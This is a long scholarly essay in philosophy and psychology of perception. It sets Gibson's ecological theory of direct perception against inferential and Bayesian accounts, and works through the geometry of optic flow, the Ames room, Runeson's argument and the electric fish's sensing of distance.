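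Some ecological psychologists still object to the way philosophers use illusions. Favela and Chemero (2016) defend direct realism, the view that perceivers perceive things themselves, not inner stand-ins for them. They argue that the "problem of illusion" disappears once perception is understood as a creature's active engagement with affordances, and they question whether "illusion" means much within an ecological framework. Their argument may protect direct realism, but it doesn't affect the experimental method. An experimenter who changes the optic flow while the room stays still is separating a pattern from what it specifies, whether or not the result is called an illusion. The two sides agree more than their rhetoric suggests on how to discover which variables an animal uses.

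### From the light to the layout

Fodor and Pylyshyn's central argument concerns how the perceiver gets from light to surfaces if vision detects only light. Picking up the fact that the light has a certain pattern is a different state of mind from perceiving that the surfaces have a certain arrangement. The first normally causes the second, so some process must connect them. They argue that the only available candidate is inference, in which the perceiver uses knowledge of how light and surfaces are correlated.

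They think Gibson obscures this step when he talks of picking up the information in the light. They say that, for Gibson, light contains information about a surface just when the two are correlated. The frequency of light can affect a receptor, but any correlation between that frequency and the colour of a surface can't. An animal could therefore pick up an informative pattern without taking it to mean anything. They conclude that perceiving the layout requires inference even when the correlation is perfect. If they are right, Warren could find a specifying variable for every perceivable property without showing that perception works without inference.

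Gibson rejected the idea that picking up information begins with noticing what the light is like. In *The Psychology of Representation*, he treats obtaining optical information and having visual sensations as separate processes, and says that sensations at best accompany perceiving. For example, a good caricature can carry the same information as another picture even though the light from the two differs from point to point. If he is right, the perceiver has no belief about the light to use as a premise for an inference.

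The case against Gibson is weakest on whether pickup is inference. It shows that a causal chain runs from the light to the percept, which nobody denied. To show that this chain is literally an inference, Fodor and Pylyshyn would have to show that the state caused by the light works as a premise. They even allow in a footnote that the outputs of the detectors may be inaccessible to the organism and serve only to put percepts together. Their remaining argument is that the inferential account has no rivals, and its strength depends on how thoroughly people have looked for them.

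A device can get from a signal to a distant fact, and go wrong when the surroundings change, without inferring anything. A speedometer is an example, though Fodor and Pylyshyn use it for another purpose. They grant that perceiving change need not involve remembering one moment and comparing it with the next, since a speedometer responds to speed without storing earlier positions. A mechanical speedometer in effect responds to how fast the wheels turn, and its needle shows how fast the car is going. Suppose that its maker set it for tyres 2 m in circumference, and the owner fits tyres of 2.2 m. At a true speed of 110 km/h, the needle will show 100. The reading is wrong because the correlation between wheel rotation and road speed has changed, even though the speedometer has no beliefs about tyres.

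Fodor and Pylyshyn's second argument concerns how much light the theory may include in its sample, and it does not depend on what counts as a premise. All the light in the inhabited universe, including the light from every page in every library, may well specify everything there is to see. But a psychologist needs to know what the light causing a particular percept specifies. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this light the effective stimulus, and they think it often fits more than one state of the world.

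Fodor and Pylyshyn's best example comes from hearing. Richard Warren recorded a word, cut out one speech sound and put a cough in its place. When the cough replaces the "t" in "determine", listeners hear the whole word with a cough in the background. When the same cough replaces the "k" sound in "escape", they hear a "k". Fodor and Pylyshyn say that listeners infer the missing sound from the fragments. A Gibsonian can answer that the effective stimulus is the whole word with its cough, which is different in the two cases. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that anyone who enlarges the stimulus in this way can no longer explain why the cough sounds like a cough wherever it occurs. The example seems to show that people perceive something their present stimulation doesn't contain, but experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary seeing is often like this.

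### The ecological reply

Turvey, Shaw and Mace, who had insisted on necessary specificity, joined with Edward Reed to reply in the same journal later in 1981. They began with the purpose of perceiving, which for Fodor and Pylyshyn is to reach a judgement or belief and for Gibson is to adjust what the animal is doing. Someone writing a letter has to keep trunk, head, arm and fingers in the right relation to the desk and the paper. Most of the seeing this requires has no name, and at no point does it produce a judgement. They argued that nothing need come between an animal and the ground it sees, just as nothing comes between the animal and the ground it runs on.

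They therefore did not accept that all we ever see is light. People who claim this, they said, assume that visual contact with a thing must be a kind of physical contact, and then present it as a discovery that only light touches the eye. Gibson had said much the same to a critic who held that we are in contact only with photons. The reply is fair, but it doesn't provide a good account of what visual contact is. The hologram still shows that what people see depends on the light and not on whether an object is there.

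They answered the objection about small samples by saying that an animal in its natural surroundings can nearly always look again from somewhere else, so considering only one glimpse leaves out an essential part of how animals use their eyes. This is a good reason to study longer samples, but it doesn't explain what causes the percepts that people have after a single glimpse.

Fodor and Pylyshyn had conceded that there could be detectors for shoes if there were laws about shoes. In their reply, Turvey and his colleagues set out to show that there are laws about things that matter to animals, even if those things are not defined in physical terms. Certain South African limpets face two predators, a small sea snail and a larger starfish. Limpets above a certain size attack the snail and flee from the starfish, and still larger ones treat both as attackable. Being attackable is not a standard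 physical property and does not correspond to a fixed set of species, because it depends on the sizes of both the limpet and the predator. Yet the limpets' behaviour varies with it in an orderly way.

Their other case is the marsh periwinkle, a snail that lives among plants on the upper shore. When the advancing tide touches it, it moves by sight to the nearest stem and climbs. At low tide the same stem is only an obstacle. They said an inferential theorist has to claim that the snail represents climbability and believes that this stem has it. They raised the familiar question of where the snail could first have got such a concept, and noted that Fodor himself had argued in 1975 that a system can't use inference to gain the power to represent more than it already could.

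Suppose that a wet periwinkle would also crawl towards a dark upright stripe painted on glass. The method of separating pattern from property would then show that the snail detects dark uprights rather than climbability. Its response usually leads it to something climbable because dark uprights in a salt marsh are mostly stems. This result would count against a law about climbable things as such, and so against the reply's boldest claim. But it would not support the idea that the snail has a hypothesis about stems, because a simple response to the pattern, shaped by a marsh where that pattern is reliable, would be enough to explain the behaviour.

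People are harder to describe in this way. Fodor and Pylyshyn end with a sailor lost at sea who sees the Pole Star when the sky clears. If the sailor sees it as the star that marks north, the ship heads for port. If the sailor takes it for a firefly or just another star, the ship stays lost. The star and its light are the same in each case, so Fodor and Pylyshyn think that only a difference in how the sailor mentally represents the star can explain what happens next. Turvey and colleagues largely left such seeing-as outside their theory of perception, so this objection stands wherever recognition means more than responding suitably to what is there.

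### Can pickup be taken apart?

*Against Direct Perception* (Ullman, 1980) contrasts Gibson's theory with the view that mental processes are computations over internal representations. Shimon Ullman approached the question from computer vision, and had proved a theorem about recovering a rigid object's shape from its motion. He takes "direct" to mean that a stimulus is paired with a percept in a step that can't usefully be broken down into simpler ones. By this definition, vision isn't direct if it breaks down into simpler operations that explain how the percept comes about.

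A machine could add any two numbers from 0 to 99 by looking up the answer in a table with 10,000 entries, but for numbers up to 999 the table would need a million. A machine that adds column by column needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a way to carry. Saying that this second machine simply picks up sums would not explain how it works. The brain handles far more patterns of light than there are pairs of three-digit numbers, so it would be odd to suppose that it relies on one enormous table.

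Masking experiments support the idea that seeing has stages. Observers can normally name a letter flashed briefly on a screen. If a burst of random dots follows in the same place, they may have to guess, probably because the dots interfere within the retina. Contours that appear beside the letter without overlapping it can also hide it, but this interference seems to happen further along in the nervous system. A second mask can hide the first and make the letter visible again, so something about the letter must have survived the first mask without yet becoming visible.

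Mace replied that Ullman and Gibson meant different things by "direct perception." In Gibson's own example, seeing Niagara Falls is direct and seeing a picture of it is indirect, because the picture comes between the viewer and the water. Gibson called perception direct because no picture, whether on the retina, in the brain or in the mind, stands between perceiver and world. He still thought perceiving had parts, and he divided it into body posture, head turns, eye movements, and adjustments of the lens and pupil, which all happen together and depend on one another. Mace also admitted that Gibson never arrived at the kind of theory of internal processes that Ullman wanted.

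So the two were analyzing different things. Ullman's argument refutes the claim that nothing inside the perceiver needs explaining. It doesn't show that the inner operations are inferences, because many things work in stages without inferring, such as a piano, which has a long train of levers between key and string.

Fodor and Pylyshyn suggest a way to discover which parts recognition relies on. If people recognise a syllable by first identifying its sounds and their order, then "ba" and "pa" should seem alike in the same way as "bo" and "po", and they do. A detector that matched each syllable as a whole could not explain this pattern without some further mechanism. The same test could apply to patterns of light. If vision detects a higher-order variable as a unit, people should be poor at telling apart scenes that share the variable but differ in its components.

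Fodor and Pylyshyn also allow for compiled detectors, processes built from simpler steps but closed to the rest of what a person believes. They credit research in Gibson's tradition with finding several, but they thought that recognising objects was open to belief "through and through". Pylyshyn (1999), in *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, later argued that visual perception is cognitively impenetrable, meaning that people's beliefs and desires do not affect it. Experiments can test how far this is true. Even complete impenetrability would not settle the dispute, since Fodor and Pylyshyn say that a process can be rigid and still be inferential. But an inference that runs the same way every time and never takes account of anything else the perceiver knows starts to resemble a reflex.

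### Constraints in the world and priors in the head

A Bayesian could object to Gibson that ecological constraints such as "things rest on the ground" play the same role as priors and might as well be called priors. Warren anticipated this objection and replied in a sidebar that the constraints are facts of nature to which visual systems can adapt, whereas priors are beliefs about those facts, which the perceiver must represent internally to make inferences about the scene. A fish can swim without knowing the laws of hydrodynamics because its body and reflexes are tuned to water. Likewise, a visual system needs no representation of gravity or surface texture if its networks are tuned to the patterns they produce.

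Warren distinguishes two uses of Bayes' rule. A scientist can use it to work out how much an image reveals about a scene, given how scenes and images are in fact related. Warren does not object to this use, which describes the best that any visual system could do. Other theorists use the rule to describe what the visual system itself does, which requires the system to have knowledge of both the priors and the likelihoods. Warren complains that when theorists who talk of knowledge and belief are pressed, they tend to say they mean only filters or connection strengths in a network. In that case, Warren says, "inference" is a metaphor, and a harmful one if it leads scientists to look for stored knowledge instead of information.

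The distinction between a fact and a belief about it is sound, but a fact in the environment can't help an animal unless something inside the animal is suited to it. In the earlier case, an observer's eye is 1.6 m above the ground, and the line of sight to the foot of an object slopes down at 9.1 degrees. If the object stands on the ground, it is 10 m away. If it instead hangs from a thin wire 5 m away, with its foot 80 cm up, the foot lies on the same line of sight, so an observer with no other information will see an object 10 m away and twice its real size. A Bayesian will say that the observer relied on a prior that was false on this occasion. Warren will say that the observer's visual system is tuned to a pattern that is informative only in places where things rest on the ground. Both accounts predict the same error, so the error isn't evidence for one over the other.

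The philosopher Nico Orlandi gives an ecological reading of Bayesian perception, on which Bayesian models can be excellent descriptions of what vision achieves in a world with certain regularities, but their priors need not correspond to anything the visual system represents. The priors describe biases in how the system responds, which exist because of the way the environment is structured. Michael Rescorla, also a philosopher, is a realist about Bayesian models. He holds that when such a model explains people's judgements well, we have reason to think the visual system really does assign something like probabilities to hypotheses and revise them roughly as the model describes. A realist need not suppose that the brain stores the prior explicitly, only that some real state fills the prior's role.

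This difference is less purely verbal than it looks, because a prior should be separable from the rest of the system. For the earlier ellipse that might be a slanted disc, a prior of 0.8 for discs and likelihoods of 0.1 for a disc and 0.3 for an upright ellipse give the disc a probability of 0.57. With the same prior, a second outline with likelihoods of 0.2 for a disc and 0.3 for an upright ellipse gives the disc a probability of 0.73, so an observer should see both outlines as discs. The observer then spends a week in a place where discs and upright ellipses are equally common, but meets only the first outline, with touch to show which shape is really present. If the observer has a separate prior that falls to 0.5, the disc's probability drops to 0.25 for the first outline and 0.40 for the second. The second outline should then begin to look like an upright ellipse, even without practice.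 If the observer has only learned a response to each outline, the second should look as it did before.

Such an experiment could distinguish a system with a reusable prior from a collection of separate habits, but it couldn't show that the reusable part should be called a belief. A radio's volume knob affects every station without being a belief about any of them. Still, if people's assumptions about the world carry over from one task to another, Warren's view that all the facts stay outside the perceiver becomes harder to defend. A network tuned to one pattern at a time would not show this transfer unless its training had given it something that functions as a prior.

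### Two signals that reveal nothing separately

The newest form of the argument comes from information theory. In *Synergy Makes Direct Perception Inefficient*, de Llanza Varona and Martínez (2024) ask where ecological and computational approaches each apply, rather than treating them as rivals. They also ask what happens when an affordance depends on two senses at once.

Many staircases have a lamp with one switch at the top and one at the bottom. The lamp can be wired so that it is on when exactly one switch is up and off otherwise. Engineers call this relation exclusive or (XOR). If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other, someone who sees only one switch learns nothing about whether the lamp is on, but someone who sees both knows for certain. In information theory, each switch alone carries 0 bits of information about the lamp, and the two together carry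 1 bit, the amount needed to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Information that exists only in the combination is called synergistic.

de Llanza Varona and Martínez built a small model of a perceiver in this position. Something in the world has one of four colours and one of four loudnesses, and the two together determine the value of an affordance, such as how much food is there:

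| | Loudness 1 | Loudness 2 | Loudness 3 | Loudness 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Colour 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One sense detects the colour and the other the loudness. Each can send only one of two signals to a later stage, which estimates the value from the signals of both senses. The question is how each sense should sort its four states into two groups.

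In direct encoding, each sense sends as much information about the affordance as it can. The average value is 0.5 for colours 1 and 4 and 0.75 for colours 2 and 3, so the colour sense uses one signal for the first pair and another for the second. The loudness sense does the same. The later stage then estimates the value as the average of the four squares that fit the two signals. Its mean squared error is 0.44, only slightly better than the 0.48 of a perceiver who ignored both senses and always guessed the overall average, 0.625.

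In indirect encoding, the two senses are chosen together so that the later stage can make the best estimate of the affordance. The colour sense now puts colours 1 and 2 in one group and 3 and 4 in the other, and the loudness sense groups loudnesses in the same way. Each signal alone gives the approximate colour or loudness but no information about the affordance, since the average value in each group is 0.625. Together the signals identify a corner of the table, and the error falls to 0.09. The estimate is more accurate when each sense encodes its own stimulation and the later stage works out the affordance.

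They acknowledge that they chose the table to make this point, so they also tried the two strategies on small photographs of people from a standard set. They treated the brightness of each spot as the value of an affordance, its row as what one sense detects, and its column as what the other detects. Each image had 32 rows and 32 columns, and each sense could send eight different signals. Indirect encoding again gave smaller errors, and the errors were smaller when the signals carried more synergistic information. But the rows and columns of a photograph are not two senses, and this test doesn't show how often real affordances are synergistic. On that question, they cite research on animals, including rats that were better at judging whether a grating was horizontal or vertical when they could use sight and touch together.

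How much this weakens the case for direct perception depends on whether one accepts that, if perception is direct, each sense must detect the affordance by itself. Some ecological psychologists have said instead that animals pick up patterns in a *global array* that spans all the senses. In the table, the pattern that matters is the relation between colour and loudness, which a Gibsonian would call a higher-order variable. In Warren's own account, bumblebees judge the width of a gap from optic flow combined with signals from the neck, so Warren clearly doesn't think that each sense must work alone.

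de Llanza Varona and Martínez answer that the eye and the ear are not in contact with each other. Signals from each travel along separate nerves that can't carry everything, and the brain can combine them only afterwards. This seems decisive against the idea that perceivers need no internal processing. It also gives a reason why the brain might carry signals about stimulation itself, which is roughly what Helmholtz thought and Gibson denied. The advantage depends on the narrow channel, however. If each sense in the model could send four signals instead of two, it could report its state exactly, and the later stage could get every value right.

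The model also doesn't show that the later stage draws inferences in the literal sense. That stage has to respond correctly to each of four pairs of signals, and a network could be tuned to do this without representing why the responses are right. The paper claims only that efficient perception here needs "a modicum of computation". Warren can accept that claim because a tuned network does compute, but it contradicts the view that the environment makes computation unnecessary.

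### What experiments can decide

Several of these disputes are empirical. Researchers can find out how much a brief sample of stimulation leaves undetermined, whether people's percepts go beyond that sample, and whether being told something changes what they see. They can test whether perception has intermediate stages by interrupting it, and look for reusable priors by checking what carries over to unpracticed stimuli. They can also measure, for each animal, how often senses must combine to reveal an affordance.

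These measurements would not settle every disagreement. Even if everyone agreed on which variable in the light a goshawk uses, which cells respond to it and how their activity moves the wings, Fodor and Pylyshyn would still call the passage from light to layout an inference, however reliable the variable was, and Warren would still call it tuning. If "inference" covers any process that gets from a signal to a correct response about something else, then both pickup and the working of a speedometer count as inference. Helmholtz's theory is worth disputing only on a stricter meaning, which requires represented premises and a conclusion derived from them. Reliable responses alone don't establish inference in this sense, so the inferential theorist has to find the premises.

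## What geometry shows about the information in light

Deriving a property of the scene from the light also requires premises, such as that the ground is level or that objects keep their shape. These are conditions the surroundings must meet, and stating them shows when the light is enough to determine the property.

### The horizon ratio

Suppose a person stands on level ground with eyes at height E, facing the middle of a gap of width G at distance d. The horizon is at eye level, so the angle α from the horizon down to the foot of the gap satisfies tan α = E/d. If β is half the gap's horizontal visual angle, then tan β = (G/2)/d. Dividing the second equation by the first removes the distance:

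G/E = 2 tan β / tan α.

For an eye height of 1.6 m and a gap 0.5 m wide at 5 m, tan α is 0.32 and tan β is 0.05, so G/E is 0.1/0.32, or 0.3125. At 10 m, both tangents halve, so the ratio stays the same. Warren puts shoulder width at about a quarter of standing eye height, so this gap is about 1.25 times as wide as the person's shoulders. Someone who wants to walk through it does not need to know its distance or width in metres.

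A similar ratio gives an object's height H. If γ is the angle from the horizon up to its top, then H/E = (tan α + tan γ)/tan α. This ratio distinguishes the two posts that had the same visual angle when they floated with their middles at eye level. When they stand on the ground, their visual angles still differ by less than a tenth of a degree. The 1 m post at 10 m has tan α = 0.16 and tan γ = −0.06, because its top is below the horizon, so it is 0.625 eye heights tall. The 2 m post at 20 m rises above the horizon, with tan α = 0.08 and tan γ = 0.02, so it is 1.25 eye heights tall.

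The derivation assumes that the ground is level and that the gap reaches down to it. If the gap's lower edge is at height b, then tan α is (E − b)/d, and the formula gives G/(E − b) instead of G/E. A window 0.5 m wide with its sill 0.8 m up would come out as 1 m wide. A hidden false floor should cause the same kind of error in people who rely on the ratio. The formula is useless for a bird flying between branches, because the gap doesn't reach the ground and the bird's height keeps changing.

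Even where the assumptions hold, the ratio is more sensitive to error at greater distances. An observer who underestimates α by half a degree will judge the 0.5 m gap to be 0.52 m wide at 5 m, but 0.69 m wide at 50 m, where α is less than 2 degrees.

### Heading and time to contact

Movement provides information that does not depend on the ground. During the Second World War, Gibson's unit filmed landings from the nose of an aircraft and traced how points in the picture moved. The points streamed outwards from a single point, the focus of expansion, which marked the direction of travel. Gibson may not have been the first to describe this pattern. According to Warren, a classified British report by G. C. Grindley from March 1942 already contained a diagram of it and its basic equation.

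Let an observer move in a straight line at speed V. A stationary point lies at distance d, in a direction at angle φ from the line of travel. Only the part of the observer's velocity at right angles to the line of sight, V sin φ, changes the point's direction, so

dφ/dt = V sin φ / d.

If someone walks at 1.5 m per second and a lamp post is 10 m away, 30 degrees off the path, the post's direction changes by 1.5 × sin 30°/10 = 0.075 radians per second, or about 4.3 degrees per second. Straight ahead, the angle is zero and so is the motion, so the focus of expansion, the point from which the visual motion spreads outward, marks the heading. One can find this point by extending the paths of several moving points in the image backwards until they meet. This doesn't require knowing any distances, but most of the surroundings must be stationary.

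If the eye turns while the observer is moving, the point that stays still on the retina may not be the point the observer is heading toward. But turning the eye shifts near and far points in the same direction by the same angle, so any difference between their motions comes only from the observer's travel.

The psychologist David Lee applied the same geometry to timing. Suppose an object of width s comes straight at the eye at constant speed V. While its visual angle θ is small, θ is about s/d and grows at a rate of sV/d². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

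θ / (dθ/dt) = d/V,

which is the time left before contact. A ball 7 cm across that is 14 m away and travelling at 28 m per second has a visual angle of 0.005 radians, growing at 0.01 radians per second, so it will arrive in half a second. The size, distance and speed of the ball all drop out. As Rogers explains, Lee thought that timing, not distance, was often what an animal needed to control its actions.

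This result also requires the object to stay the same size and approach at a constant speed. A balloon's visual angle grows as someone inflates it, even though the balloon is not approaching. A falling object speeds up, so the ratio overestimates the time left. If a ball dropped from rest takes one second to reach a camera below, then after half a second it is 3.675 m away and moving at 4.9 m per second. The ratio gives 0.75 seconds, but only 0.5 seconds remain.

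### Where absolute scale comes from

In both equations, speed and distance occur only as a ratio. If every distance in a street were a tenth as large and the observer moved at a tenth of the speed, the flow would be the same. Flow alone therefore gives distances in seconds of travel, not in metres, however precisely it is measured.

Turning an eye in its socket barely moves the point of observation. Leaning sideways does move it, and shows that an arrow is nearer than the wall behind it. But to tell a small arrow near the wall of a small room from a large arrow near the wall of a large room, the observer needs to know how far they leaned or have another length for comparison. Favela and Chemero overlook these limits when they write that moving your eyes gives enough information to tell how far away an arrow is.

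For animals that walk, eye height can supply the length needed to judge size. Warren notes that the focus of expansion on surrounding surfaces is at the walker's own eye height, so an object's size relative to eye height is available even where no horizon is visible. This gives size in units of the animal's body rather than in metres, which suits an account of vision as a guide to action.

A flying bumblebee has neither a constant eye height nor stereoscopic vision, which uses the known separation of two eyes. Warren's derivation gets a length from gravity instead. In front of a narrow gap, the bee moves from side to side by rolling its body while keeping its head level. A hovering body that rolls through a small angle of ρ radians accelerates sideways at gρ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Starting from rest, its sideways speed after t seconds is gρt. If the roll is 0.1 radians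 and lasts a tenth of a second, the speed is 9.8 × 0.1 × 0.1, or just under 0.1 m per second.

Suppose that one edge of the gap lies at right angles to this movement and its direction changes by 2 radians per second. The flow equation then gives a distance to the edge of 0.098/2 m, or about 5 cm. The width of the gap can be calculated by trigonometry from the distances and directions of both edges. Sensory hairs on the neck presumably register the roll. The bee does not need to know the value of g, because it often touches the edges of small gaps and could learn from those contacts which readings go with gaps it can fit through. The derivation assumes that each sideways movement starts from rest and that no gust of wind pushes the bee.

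### Four points in three views

The flow equation relates the motion of single points to their distances. In 1979, Ullman proved a theorem about the shape of a whole rigid object. Three orthographic views of four points on the object, not all in one plane, determine the three-dimensional arrangement of the points and the directions of the views, except that the arrangement could be mirrored in depth. An orthographic view is one formed by parallel rays of light, and the rays from an object are very nearly parallel when it is far away compared with its size.

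Longuet-Higgins (1991), in *A method of obtaining the relative positions of 4 points*, showed by counting unknowns and equations why three views of four points are enough to recover their relative positions. Take one of the points as the origin. Each of the other three has an unknown depth in each view, which makes nine unknowns. Two rotations relate the first view to the other two, and each takes three numbers to describe, which brings the total to fifteen. If the object is rigid, each rotation must carry the three coordinates of each of the three points to their new values. This gives eighteen equations, three more than the number of unknowns, and the extra three serve as checks.

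Two views, like the speeds of points on a turning object, do not determine the object's depth, although by the same count they give nine equations for nine unknowns. When Longuet-Higgins solved these equations, the angle between the viewing directions remained undetermined, and one equation turned out to be only a check. Two views can still reveal that an object is not rigid. *Structure from two orthographic views of rigid motion* (Bennett, Hoffman and colleagues, 1989) presents an algorithm that decides whether a pair of views is compatible with a rigid object.

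The theorem fails without the assumption of rigidity, because any depths assigned to the four points in each of the three views describe a possible motion of four separate points. For example, dots sliding around on a flat computer screen can reproduce every view of a turning object. The spare equations provide a test of rigidity, since points that move independently will hardly ever satisfy them by chance, but dots that a programmer has arranged to mimic a rigid object will always pass.

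The method also fails if the object turns only about the line of sight, since the views then differ only by a rotation of the picture. The mirrored solution remains as long as the rays are parallel, but at close range perspective can rule it out, because the mirrored object would have to change shape from view to view.

Longuet-Higgins also extended the method to perspective views and tested it on simulated points with small random errors in their image positions. When the viewing distances were seven to nine times the separation of the points, the method recovered the rotation between two views almost exactly. With distances ten times greater and errors of the same size, the recovered rotation was wrong by about 13 degrees. The method found no solution for one nearly flat set of points. The information is available in all these cases, since the true image positions would give the right answer,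 but a real eye measures those positions imperfectly.

### The Ames room

Someone who looks with one motionless eye gets none of the information that movement provides. Adelbert Ames Jr. designed a distorted room that looks rectangular through a peephole. Two people of the same height standing in its far corners look like a giant and a dwarf, and they seem to grow and shrink when they change places. Because many later "Ames rooms" have other shapes, Myrov, Gorina and colleagues worked out the exact geometry of Ames's original in *Understanding the geometrical properties of an Ames room and controlling it systematically* (2024).

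A cubic room with a peephole in the middle of one wall can be distorted without changing the image at the peephole. Suppose the left wall's corners are moved away along their lines of sight to 1.5 times their original distance from the peephole, and the right wall's corners are moved closer along theirs to 0.75 times their original distance. The image stays the same because every corner is still in the same direction from the peephole. The far wall now slants by 33.7 degrees, and its left-hand corners are twice as far from the peephole as its right-hand ones. An object in the far left corner therefore has about half the visual angle of an identical object in the far right corner.

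Nothing in this construction is special to rooms. Myrov and colleagues give a rule that works for any scene. Measure the position of each point from the eye as (X, Y, Z), and divide all three coordinates by

U = aX + bY + cZ + k,

where a, b, c and k are the same for the whole scene and U is positive. Dividing the coordinates by one number slides a point along its line of sight, so the image does not change. Flat surfaces stay flat and straight edges stay straight, whatever the four numbers are. The number k changes only the size of the scene, while a, b and c distort it in three independent ways. Parallel edges may stop being parallel, and right angles may change. So even an observer who somehow knew which surfaces were flat could not recover the shape of the room from one view. If surfaces may also bend, each point can slide separately, and there are far more equivalent configurations.

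In *When is an illusion not an illusion?* (2022), Rogers argues that the Ames room should not count as an illusion, because the light at the peephole is the same as the light from a rectangular room. Gregory, who held the opposing view of perception, had also written in 1966 that the room must look normal when seen from the right position. The identical light explains why the two rooms must look alike, as both writers say, but not why both look rectangular rather than lopsided. *The Nature of Illusions* (2022), Tyler's reply to Rogers, attributes this to a tendency to see angles as right angles when there is no strong information to the contrary.

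### Runeson's argument

In 1988, Runeson argued that equivalent configurations, meaning different layouts that produce the same image, are geometrically possible but have little bearing on how vision works. *Runeson, Nomic Constraints, and Coincidences* (2010), a post on the blog The Bounds of Cognition, quotes the calculation behind this. It concerns a room made of six flat panels, with a peephole in the near one. The near panel is fixed, and each of the other five can tilt about its centre in two directions, so the room can vary in ten ways. With ten settings for each, there are 10¹⁰ possible rooms. To keep the image the same, every corner has to stay on its line of sight, so tilting one panel forces changes in the others. Only two of the ten tilts can be set freely, which leaves 100 rooms with the same image. The chance that a random room is one of them is 1 in 100 million, and Runeson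 adds that furniture would make it far smaller.

The exact figure depends on the arbitrary choice of ten settings. The bigger problem is that it doesn't account for what an observer already knows from the image, which is that the room is one of the 100. If all the rooms were equally common, a cube would be no more likely than any of the other 99. Runeson's conclusion therefore also depends on the fact that builders make some shapes much more often than chance would. Suppose that one room in a thousand is exactly this cube and all the rest are random. The chance of meeting the cube is then 0.001, while the chance of meeting one of its 99 equivalents is about 0.00000001. Given the image, the probability that the room is a cube is 0.99999.

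Runeson's argument works well in a world where regular shapes are even slightly common. It does not show that one static image could specify a room's shape without that regularity. Runeson did not claim that it could, and asked instead whether physical and ecological constraints rule out the distorted rooms. A visual system that evolved among regular structures would not have needed to handle a room that a psychologist designed by working backwards from an image.

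The post mostly accepts this account of the Ames room but doubts that it extends to other ambiguities. When one tile partly covers another, we see the covered tile as continuing behind it, although there might be two separate tiles on either side. There might also be a hole in a table under a book, or in the back of an apple. These alternatives don't require a specially built room, and apples with a bite out of the far side are common. Followers of Gibson reply in the comments that a perceiver can pick up the book or turn the apple round. People can do this, but they see a whole apple before they turn it. A second post on the same blog, *This is so hard to interpret, it could be philosophy* (2010), says it is unclear whether Runeson meant his conclusion to cover every static view or only the Ames room.

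Movement distinguishes the Ames room from a cubic room better than odds do, because it requires no assumption about how common right angles are. If a window replaces the peephole and the eye moves 10 cm to the right, the directions of the far corners in the cubic room change by about 4.1 degrees on the left and 4.4 on the right. In the distorted room, they change by about 2.7 and 5.9 degrees, so the two rooms become optically different when the eye moves.

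This does not necessarily make the illusion disappear. Myrov and colleagues report that several studies found it weaker but still present when people looked with both eyes. They suggest that the plain walls in two of those studies provided little binocular information. Runeson argued that the illusion persists because the static pattern typical of a rectangular room is still there and now conflicts with the other information.

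Perceiving a room's shape by moving also relies on an assumption, that the room keeps its shape while the observer moves. Walls that slid in step with the observer's head could produce the flow of any room, and a virtual-reality headset does much the same with two small screens. Movement therefore does not remove the need for an assumption, but it allows a far safer one than assuming that corners are square, because rooms very rarely change shape, while many buildings have corners that are not square.

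### The same assumption in two vocabularies

Ecological and Bayesian theorists can both accept every derivation so far, but they describe the assumptions, such as rigidity, differently. Because receptors are noisy, the three spare equations in Ullman's problem will never balance exactly, even for a rigid object. A visual system that used them would have to tolerate some discrepancy.

A Bayesian can calculate how large a discrepancy an observer should accept and still judge an object rigid. In an invented example, noise gives rigid objects discrepancies that follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, while objects that bend produce every discrepancy from −50 to 50 equally often. If 99 per cent of objects are rigid, "rigid" is the more probable answer for discrepancies up to about 4.1. If only half are rigid, the limit drops to about 2.7. The Bayesian will say that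 the observer has a prior for rigidity, which sets the limit.

An ecological theorist will say that a mechanism with a limit of 4.1 is tuned to a world in which most things are rigid. Rogers takes a similar view of assumptions in general, arguing that engineers have to add them to a machine, but that they are part of how an evolved visual system works because the environment it evolved in nearly always met them. According to one comment on Runeson's calculation, likelihood matters while the mechanism is evolving but plays no part when the animal looks at something.

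The limit is the same number in both descriptions, and no fact about light can show whether the visual system represents how common rigid objects are.

### What a proof can establish

A proof about optics can show that information about a property is available under stated conditions, but not that anyone uses it. Jan Koenderink and Andrea van Doorn proved in 1976 that the changing optic array contains information about the shapes of objects. As Rogers points out, their proof left open how well people can use that information.

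Such a proof also cannot show that perception works without inference, because the geometry of moving images is compatible with processes that use premises and with processes that do not. Ullman himself criticized direct perception, and Longuet-Higgins's program recovers the object from the images through a long calculation with rigidity as a premise. By contrast, Ken Nakayama and Jack Loomis proposed in 1974 that a single kind of nerve cell could detect the edges of surfaces from optic flow. The cell, which does not seem to rely on a premise, would compare the motion in the middle of a small region with the motion around it and respond when they differed.

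Proofs that information is missing put tighter limits on theories of the perceiver. If someone with one motionless eye could reliably tell the Ames room from a rectangular one, they would have to be using something other than the directions of its edges and corners, such as shading. And when people at the peephole see a definite rectangular room, some bias in the perceiver must contribute, because the image alone is not enough to distinguish that room from all the others that would look the same.

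## Experiments on distance, steering and gaps in animals and people

Experimenters can test whether an animal uses a pattern by changing only that pattern. One of the clearest results of this kind comes from a sense that does not depend on light.

### Distance from an electric shadow

The African fish *Gnathonemus petersii* lives in muddy rivers and feeds at night. An organ in its tail gives off brief pulses of less than a volt, which create an electric field around its body. Thousands of receptors in the skin register the voltage. A nearby object distorts the field and casts a kind of electric shadow on the skin. An insect larva conducts better than water, so it raises the voltage at the centre of the shadow and lowers it in the surrounding ring. A stone does the reverse. The fish can sense objects this way up to about 12 cm away.

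The position of the shadow's peak gives the object's direction, but the shadow's width and strength do not give the distance. The shadow is wider when the object is farther away, but also when the object is bigger. The peak weakens with distance, but its strength also depends on the object's size and material. The problem looks as ill-posed as that of the two posts with the same visual angle.

Gerhard von der Emde and colleagues found a higher-order variable that separates distance from the object's other properties. It is the steepest slope of the shadow's edge, on the side towards the fish's head, divided by the shadow's peak amplitude. The shadow blurs as the object gets farther away, so the ratio falls with distance. A change of material that doubles the amplitude also doubles the slope, so the ratio stays the same.

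The ratio fails for a metal sphere, whose shadow has an unusually shallow slope for its amplitude. A sphere 3 cm away has the same ratio as a cube 4.5 cm away. Fish that use the ratio should therefore see the sphere as 1.5 cm too far away, and Warren reports that their choices between spheres and cubes shifted by that amount. This error is stronger evidence that the fish use the ratio than correct choices would be, because many other variables could also lead to correct choices but few would produce this error.

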